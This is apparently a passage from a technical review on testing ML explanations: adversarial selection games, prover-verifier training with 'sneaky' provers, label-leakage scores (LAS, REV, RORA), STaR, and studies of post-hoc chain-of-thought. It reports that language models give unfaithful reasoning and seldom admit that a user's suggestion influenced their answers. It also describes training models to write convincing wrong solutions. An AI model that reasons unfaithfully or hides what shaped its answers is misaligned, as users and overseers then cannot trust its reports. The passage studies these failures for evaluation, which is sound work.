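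Wäldchen and colleagues show that an uninformative selection can still satisfy the adversary. Their counterexample uses four film reviews in which one word reverses the meaning of another, and the selector uses "The" to signal the reversal. These four invented reviews have the same structure:

| Review | Label | Selected | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is truly good | Positive | good | The film is truly |
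| The film is hardly good | Negative | The, good | film is hardly |
| The film is truly bad | Negative | bad | The film is truly |
| The film is hardly bad | Positive | The, bad | film is hardly |

Every selection is different, so a predictor that has learned the code is always right. Each set of leftover words occurs once with each label, so the adversary can only guess. Yet the selected words don't indicate the label by themselves. "The" and "good" both occur in one positive and one negative review, as do "The" and "bad".

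Morgana would defeat this code on every review. For "The film is truly good", Morgana can select "The" and "good", which Arthur has learned to treat as negative. For "The film is hardly good", Morgana can select "good" alone. The leftover adversary misses the code because it never tries to send the predictor a misleading selection. Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that such codes will arise often in practice, but any guarantee for the leftover method would have to rule them out.

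*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the wrong-label test. It trains three models for each class. One selects evidence for the class from texts that belong to it, another selects evidence for the same class from texts that don't, and the third is trained to distinguish the two selections. For the hospital, such a system would give the clinician both the best evidence for readmission and the best evidence against it.

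Chang and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that the game favours meaningful evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues criticise the proof for assuming that features are independent and that each selector shows only one feature at a time, without regard to context. Their own bound provides a measure of how informative the evidence is when the players are imperfect, which Chang and colleagues' proof lacks.

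Showing the scorer both sides at once, as in the "debate" method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is not always enough. Wäldchen and colleagues have a counterexample here too, in which each case is a pair of neighbouring whole numbers, such as (3, 4) or (5, 4), and the second is always even. The class depends on whether the first number is the smaller or the larger. Merlin always shows the smaller number and its position, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum that fits. When Merlin shows a 3 in first place, Arthur considers (3, 2) and (3, 4) and correctly picks (3, 4).

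Morgana can't mislead Arthur by adding the other number, because the two numbers together identify the pair. But except at the ends of the list, each number occurs once in each class, so one number alone doesn't indicate the class. If Arthur had to answer from Morgana's selection alone, Morgana could show the 4 in second place and Arthur would wrongly pick (5, 4). The wrong-label test therefore has to give the scorer only the misleading selection.

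### Prover-verifier training of language models

The same idea can be used to train a language model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In a *prover-verifier game*, the verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and the prover tries to get a high estimate, sometimes for a correct solution and sometimes for a wrong one.

Such training can make the prover less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, cite a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model trained this way scored about 60 percent on school maths problems, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the "legibility tax".

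Kim and Lee avoid it by using two models. They first train a solver to get answers right, then leave it unchanged. The second model, the translator, has two roles. As the faithful translator, it rewrites the solver's solution in a form that is easier to check and must keep the solver's answer. As the "sneaky" translator, it must write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The sneaky translator receives the true answer, because otherwise it would have to solve the problem itself to know which answer to avoid. The faithful translator receives only the solver's solution, so its explanations don't depend on being told the true answer.

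The solver got 57.0 percent of 1,024 test problems right, and 56.9 percent of the translated solutions were correct. A single prover trained by a method similar to the 2024 one got 22.3 percent right. Kim and Lee note that the single prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may account for some of the difference.

The evidence that the solutions became easier to check is weaker. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. The faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. But Kim and Lee did no tests with people, and a person may not be able to check a solution that a small model can.

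### How strong is the adversary?

A wrong-label test gives only a lower limit on how often a scorer can be fooled, unless the evaluator can try every selection of features. This is possible for the full census data, where there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of the 14 features. Discharge summaries allow too many selections, so the evaluator has to rely on a partial search or a trained network, and a stronger one might fool the scorer in cases where the first failed.

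Training can also weaken the adversary. Wäldchen and colleagues found that once Arthur is hard to fool, a Morgana network has little to learn from and its training diverges. If Arthur then develops a new weakness, Morgana takes a while to recover and exploit it. A soundness score measured in the meantime would overstate how hard Arthur is to fool. An optimiser that runs a new search for each image finds such weaknesses immediately, so it makes a better final test even if a network was used in training.

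Merlin and Arthur can also get stuck. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes a selector that starts by choosing the less informative of two sentences. The predictor learns to use only that sentence, so the selector never switches to the better one because doing so would make the predictions worse. In the paper's illustration, both players get −2 in this state. They would each get −1 if they switched together, but −10 if the selector switched alone. The bound of Wäldchen and colleagues still holds in this state because it doesn't require optimal play, but the explanations will be poorer than they could be.

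Bordt and colleagues give another reason to use a strong adversary. They applied four methods, including LIME and two versions of SHAP, to the same prediction and got clearly different explanations. One version of SHAP gave a large weight to the first of the person's 12 features, while a method called DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. A bank defending a loan refusal could choose, from several reputable methods, the one whose explanation is hardest to contest.

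The adversary should therefore also be able to choose a method for each case. Suppose that three methods can each convince the scorer of a false label in 10 percent of cases. If those cases don't overlap, a provider who picks the best method for each case can succeed in 30 percent of them. Testing the methods separately would not reveal this. An outside auditor could run the combined test. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) suggests that regulators could require commercial classifiers to have high completeness and soundness, and that auditors could check the soundness by trying to fool Arthur themselves.

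Bordt and colleagues doubt the value of testing explanations when the provider and recipient have opposing interests. They argue that the tests can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly. This objection is weaker against a Merlin-Arthur classifier, because Arthur decides from the selection alone, so the provider can't add a more flattering explanation afterwards.

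#### Coverage

Arthur avoids being fooled partly by declining to label some cases, which someone else must then handle. In a hospital, these would tend to be patients with conflicting evidence, for whom a clinician might most want help. An evaluator should therefore report how often the scorer declines for each class, because the average can look good even when the scorer declines almost every case in one class.

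#### Arthur is not the original classifier

If the hospital keeps its existing classifier and trains Arthur alongside it, high completeness and soundness are evidence that the selected words predict readmission, but not that the existing classifier uses them. Training Arthur on the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels would make Arthur's predictions closer to the classifier's, but as in AXE, the features that predict the classifier's output may not be the ones it uses. For example, if two blood measurements always rise and fall together, Merlin could show the one the classifier ignores, and Morgana couldn't use it to mislead Arthur.

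## Written explanations produced before or after the answer is known

Unlike a subset explanation, which can only repeat parts of the input, a written explanation can say anything, including the label itself. For example, "This patient was readmitted because of chest pain" tells the scorer the outcome, so the reason hardly affects the score. A written explanation can also add facts that the input doesn't contain, which makes it harder to tell whether a high score comes from a good reason or from an indirect statement of the label.

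Language models usually write explanations in one of three orders. The table shows all three for a multiple-choice question from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" The options are mouth, grocery cart, supermarket, fruit basket and fruit market. The responses are invented and illustrate a model that leans towards a wrong answer.

| Order | What the model has when it explains | Explanation | Answer |
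|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then answer | The question | Grapes are fruit, and people keep fruit in a basket. | Fruit basket |
| Answer, then explain | The question and its own answer | A fruit basket is made to hold fruit such as grapes. | Fruit basket |
| Explain a supplied answer | The question and the correct answer | Shoppers put their groceries in a cart before they pay. | Grocery cart (supplied) |

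The first two orders are prospective. A model that explains first works from the question alone, like $e(x)$, and a model that answers first works from the question and its own answer, like $e(x, \hat{y})$. The model has the true label only in the third order. A scorer that read just the explanations would choose "fruit basket" after the first two and "grocery cart" after the third. Over many questions, explanations written with the true label would point to the correct option nearly every time, no matter how often the model would have been wrong on its own.

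The full-input score is less useful for detecting this than it was for subset explanations. Lemma 2 still holds for an ideal scorer, but an ideal scorer would already account for how people shop. A real scorer, such as a small language model, may lack some of the facts in the explanation. It may therefore predict better with the explanation than with the question alone, even if the writer never had the true label.

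### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its answers. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) scored explanations by how much they helped an observer, the small language model T5-Base, predict another model's answer. The observer has to predict the answer the model gives, right or wrong, so the score does not use the true label.

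An explanation that merely restates the answer would do very well on this measure. The observer therefore also tries to predict the answer from the explanation without the question. If it succeeds, Hase and colleagues count the explanation as leaking. (Their term is about what the text gives away. In the earlier sections, label leakage depended on what the explainer had been told.) They calculate the gain from the explanations separately for the leaking and non-leaking groups, then give the two groups equal weight:

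$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}).$$

Each $G$ is the observer's accuracy with the question and explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone. Here is an invented example with 100 explanations:

| | Explanations | Right with question only | Right with question and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 62 | 78 | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 11 | 9 | −10 points |
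| All | 100 | 73 | 87 | +14 points |

The plain gain is 14 points, but the LAS is (20 − 10)/2 = 5 points. These explanations slightly mislead the observer when they don't reveal the answer.

Hase and colleagues tested four ways of generating explanations on two datasets, CommonsenseQA and SNLI. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

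| Explanations | SNLI, LAS | SNLI, observer's accuracy | CommonsenseQA, LAS | CommonsenseQA, observer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.31 | 98.36% | 14.73 | 90.11% |
| One model, explains without its answer | −15.83 | 93.72% | −7.07 | 81.05% |
| One model, explains its answer | 4.34 | 99.97% | −1.31 | 92.31% |
| Two models, explanation first | 0.55 | 93.87% | 3.76 | 82.21% |
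| Two models, an explanation for every option | 6.74 | 99.84% | 10.32 | 88.53% |

The methods that generated explanations for a particular answer outperformed their counterparts on both tasks. An explanation written to fit an answer is evidently a better guide to that answer, but the reasons in it may not be what led the model to the answer. The last method resembles the advice to read an explanation for every label, since it generates an argument for each option before a second model selects one.

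Weighting the leaking and nonleaking groups equally can make the score unstable. By the observer's estimate, about 97 percent of the human explanations for SNLI leak, so the remaining 300 or so of its 10,000 test cases would determine half of the score. The leaking group also mixes empty restatements with good reasons. Hase and colleagues say that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad, and a reason strong enough to settle the question will often reveal the answer.

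The three lead authors took the observer's place for 600 cases. Their judgements of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with the model's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but the resulting gains agreed less well (0.29). Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the observer could work out the answer from the explanation alone. Asking people which explanations they find convincing therefore tends to reward leakage, which LAS is designed to discount.

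### What an explanation adds to a restated answer

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with a sentence that only combines the question and the answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the baseline sentence says that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. One model, $g'$, predicts the answer from this baseline $b$, and another, $g$, predicts it from the baseline and the explanation $r$ together. The score is

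$$\text{REV}(x, y, r) = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b).$$

Suppose the first model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 60 percent. The second model is also given the explanation that cold slows decay, and it assigns 90 percent. The REV score is then ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41. An explanation that repeats the baseline scores about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

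Chen and colleagues trained a larger T5 model to produce explanations in each of the three orders and scored them on four datasets:

| Dataset | Written by people | Explain a supplied answer | Answer, then explain | Explain, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

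Among the model's explanations, those written for supplied answers scored highest on every dataset, and those written before the answer scored lowest. Crowdworkers who judged 230 ECQA questions ranked the three orders the same way. REV scores each explanation against the answer that accompanies it, even if that answer is wrong, so the inflation described by Lemma 1 does not explain the advantage of supplied answers. Correct answers may be easier to justify. The scoring models were also trained only on correct answers with human explanations, which could favour similar pairs.

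REV doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, so it can't show whether an explanation is misleading the reader. Chen and colleagues also scored reasoning that two large models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote before answering. GPT-3 was right 77 percent of the time and LaMDA 59 percent, yet their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. Reasoning that led to wrong answers also scored about the same as reasoning that led to right ones, and it supported whichever answer followed it.

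The baseline sentence is also a weak point. It names the answer, so a good scoring model should already be almost certain, and the explanation should have almost nothing to add. The high scores on QuaRTz are possible only because the model was far from certain. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 1.392 implies that the model typically gave the right answer a probability of at most 25 percent after reading the baseline sentence, even though each question has only two options.

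Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to remove the effect of the leaked words instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model to guess the label from the explanations alone, and find the words it relies on most.
2. Have another model rewrite those words to suit each possible label, which gives several versions of every explanation.
3. Train the scoring model on all the versions with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever changes between them.

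The RORA score is the log probability this model assigns to the true label, minus the log probability assigned by a model given only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested the score on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, by comparing human explanations with versions that gave the answer away. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation is that he is a person and people can ride horses.

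| Score | Human explanation | Human explanation plus answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA without the three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

RQ, an older measure, is the plain gain in accuracy at predicting the true label. LAS is undefined in two columns because every explanation leaks the label, which leaves the non-leaking group empty. Only the full RORA method gives the human explanation about the same score with and without the answer and ranks both versions above the empty restatements.

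RORA discounts words that give away the label, but a writer who knows the label can leave out contrary evidence without using any such words, so the evaluation is still retrospective. In the two-feature readmission example, the label-aware explainer never states an outcome, yet its score is higher than the full-input score. Jiang and colleagues had language models explain question–answer pairs from the dataset, so the models also had the true label. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.283 and the human ones 0.115, but the scores are not enough to determine how much of GPT-4's result came from having the label.

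RORA could also mistake real evidence for a leak. StrategyQA questions cover many subjects, so the words that predict the label across the whole dataset are mostly words like "true". In a hospital dataset with a single task, "chest pain" might predict readmission in hundreds of explanations, and RORA would probably treat it as a leak.

In a more recent approach, the observer predicts what the model will do on a different, related input. An explanation that only restates the first answer is not enough for this, because the second answer may differ. Using this kind of test, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that language models' explanations of their own answers raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. This is evidence about the model's behaviour, and explanations could help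 observers predict a model's answers even when those answers are wrong.

### Training on explanations of supplied answers

Explanations of supplied answers can be useful for training even if they are poor evidence of how anyone would reach the answer. STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", begins with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers:

1. The model explains and then answers every question.
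2. For each question it gets wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a new explanation.
3. The original model trains on all the explanations that ended in the correct answer, with the hints removed.
4. The newly trained model goes through the questions again, and the process repeats until accuracy stops improving.

Zelikman and colleagues call the second step *rationalization*. On CommonsenseQA, a model with six billion parameters reached 60.0 percent accuracy when trained on answers alone, 68.8 percent with STaR but no hints, and 72.5 percent with STaR and hints. On school maths problems, hints made little difference: accuracy was 10.7 percent with them and 10.1 percent without. Explanations written with hints made up 0.5 percent of the training set for those problems.

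Without the second step, the model would learn only from questions it can already solve. When given the correct answer, it can more easily produce reasoning that leads there, and some of that reasoning is general enough to work on new questions. The reported accuracies are prospective because the model gets no hints on the test questions, just as the students who trained on highlighted texts were then given unmarked ones.

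For every question that needed a hint, the model's unaided reasoning had just led to a wrong answer. Once the hint has been removed, a reader of the training set can't tell these explanations from those the model wrote unaided. Some also contain no real argument. Zelikman and colleagues found explanations in which the model stated that the answer must have some property, asserted that the chosen option had it, and concluded that the option was correct.

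Even the unaided explanations are a biased sample, because step 3 uses the true label to decide which ones to keep. On a five-option question, a model with worthless reasoning will be right about one time in five, and the filter keeps those explanations. Every retained explanation ends in the correct answer by construction. Zelikman and colleagues note that the problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess.

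Supplying the correct answer can make training data worse. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this directly by having one model write reasoning for the same problems twice, once with the answer in the prompt and once without. Both sets went through the same final-answer check and training procedure, and the models trained on reasoning written with the answer did much worse. This is compatible with the STaR result, because STaR's hints added explanations for questions that would otherwise have had none, while the 2026 comparison used answers to replace reasoning that the model could have produced without help.

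Newer training methods often give the answer to a teacher instead of having the model copy an explanation. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student writes a solution, and a frozen copy of the same model reads the correct solution and then scores the student's text word by word. Knowledge of the true label seems to matter less here than one might expect:

- With Qwen models, *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found that teachers who had the answer or full solution improved students by about 0.6 points more than teachers who had neither, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a teacher with the answer to another problem improved the student. With SmolLM3, a full solution added a clearer 2.0 points partway through training.
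- *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) averaged results over five models. Students did better when the teacher saw an unrelated problem with its solution than when it saw the correct final answer alone.
- *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that teachers allowed to reason at length improved students that answered without such reasoning, whether or not the teachers had the solution.

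*Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) points out that the teacher sees a complete solution during training, while the student will have only the question. It adds that the solution ties general methods to the numbers and wording of one problem, and proposes giving the teacher an outline of the problem's structure instead.

Training on explanations does not always help. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), models trained only on labels predicted dementia better than models also trained on machine-written explanations. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.504 with labels alone and 0.313 with free-form explanations added. This compares training with and without explanations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of telling the explanation writer the answer.

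### When the model has already made up its mind

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it may have already settled on the answer internally and then written reasoning that leads to it. Researchers call this *post-hoc reasoning*. The reasoning usually depends only on the model's own answer, not the true label, so it gives a scorer that reads it no unfair advantage in predicting that label. However, readers may mistake the reasoning for an account of how the model decided.

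*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looked for such early decisions by reading a model's eventual answer from its internal activity, then trying to change the answer by altering that activity. Most of the experiments used models without special training in long reasoning. In the one reasoning model tested, the researchers had some success in reading the answer but little in changing it. They argue that reasoning models also have reason to decide early, because a model that is already confident gains little by working everything out again and may even do better to ignore a faulty step and return to its first answer.

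Researchers often look for post-hoc reasoning by checking whether a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the answer stayed the same mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common where the belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful.

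A reader who sees only the text of an explanation may be unable to tell whether the answer came first. To create a model that certainly reasons after the fact, *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) put the correct answer (the true label) in each training prompt and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. The model learned to produce the same text that an ordinary comparison model learned to produce without the answer.

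### Checking a model's account of its own answer

In two other studies from 2026, researchers changed the input and compared the models' explanations with what the models then did. Both studies concern the model's own answer, not whether that answer is correct.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that take text and images, on four tasks. In one, a model assigned genres to 300 films from a plot summary and a poster. After answering with both, it had to say what it would have answered from each alone. After answering with one, it had to say what it would answer if it also had the other. The researchers then ran the model on those inputs. (They call the first kind of claim retrospective and the second prospective, but the words refer to evidence the model has or hasn't seen, not to the true label.)

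The models' explanations often described one input as enough when it wasn't. The plot summary alone decided the genres in 48.8 percent of cases according to the explanations, but in 25.5 percent according to the tests. Neither input alone reproduced the joint answer in 38 percent of cases, compared with the 14.3 percent implied by the explanations.

They were worse at predicting the effect of missing evidence. The table gives the median share of answers that changed when the researchers restored the missing input.

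| Task | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Film genres | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 34.4% |
| Driving questions with half the cameras missing | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 7.4% |

The median share of changes that models predicted was at most 9.6 percent on every task. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed.

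These figures probably overstate how much the missing evidence mattered. A film can have several genres, and adding or dropping one counted as a change. The answers before and after also came from differently worded prompts, and the first prompt told the model it was normal to repeat an answer. When the researchers removed that remark for two models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3 to 32.0 percent. Across all the alternative wordings, actual changes still outnumbered predicted ones in 52 of 64 combinations.

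In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the supplied answers in STaR. A user asks a question and suggests an answer, which may be right or wrong, and the model must state whether it relied on the suggestion. If the suggestion is the true label, an explanation that relies on it is retrospective, though not identified as such.

To test whether the suggestion influenced the model's answer, the researchers asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but repeated it at most once in the four trials. They counted it as not influential if the model gave the suggested answer in at least three of the trials, or had not given it originally. They discarded the unclear cases.

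Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged influential suggestions only 1 to 31 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 percent of them, but it also credited 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55 percent of the influential suggestions and credited 23 percent of the others. No model scored above 0.66 when accuracy was averaged over the two kinds of suggestion, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

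Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models with a method called CREDIT, which uses the results of the trials to correct only the final line about what the answer relied on, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning instead raised accuracy in the reasoning to 0.74, but accuracy in the final answer, which the user reads, stayed at chance. One model trained with CREDIT still made mistakes in about one response in six, and training only on user suggestions made models less accurate about other sources, such as search results.

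Repeating the question is important because models can give different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests of faithfulness that rely on a single run, since a changed answer may be ordinary variation. Zhou and colleagues' four trials reduce this problem. Javadov and colleagues took one response per input but set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which removes deliberate randomness.

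### Explanations written before an experiment

In the forecasting experiments by Ning and colleagues, an AI agent explained planned changes to machine-learning systems before anyone knew the results. The forecaster, also a language model, received either the experiment's description alone, the description with its matching explanation, or the description with an explanation from another case. Explanations from other cases are a useful control because they have the same style and form but are not about the case being forecast.

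Across 336 cases in three studies, the researchers could not confirm that explanations improved forecasts. In 72 cases about predicting the effects of chemicals, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the matching explanation and 0.0202 with a borrowed one. Explanations did make repeated forecasts of the same result more alike, reducing the difference between two forecasts by 64.5 percent with the matching explanation and 59.1 percent with a borrowed one. Agreement between forecasters who have read the same explanation therefore doesn't show that the explanation is right.

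In two of the studies, the comparison with borrowed explanations was demanding because the borrowed explanation was about the same change to the same task and differed only in a random seed, so a good explanation could have suited both cases. In the third study, the borrowed explanation came from a different change, and the matching explanation reduced the error on one measure, though only just beyond what chance could explain. Its advantage over the plain description was still unconfirmed.

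The researchers also checked that the forecaster could use a good explanation. In 40 further cases, they wrote their own notes on whether the hidden relationship in the data was linear, which largely determined whether the planned change would help. The average error fell from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8 with a true note and rose to 8.2 with a false one. Since the forecaster did respond to these notes, the agent's own explanations probably contained little it could use. In one study, the agent made 111 explicit predictions, and 109 of them were that the change would help. The 111 predictions were right 58.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent for predicting an improvement every time.
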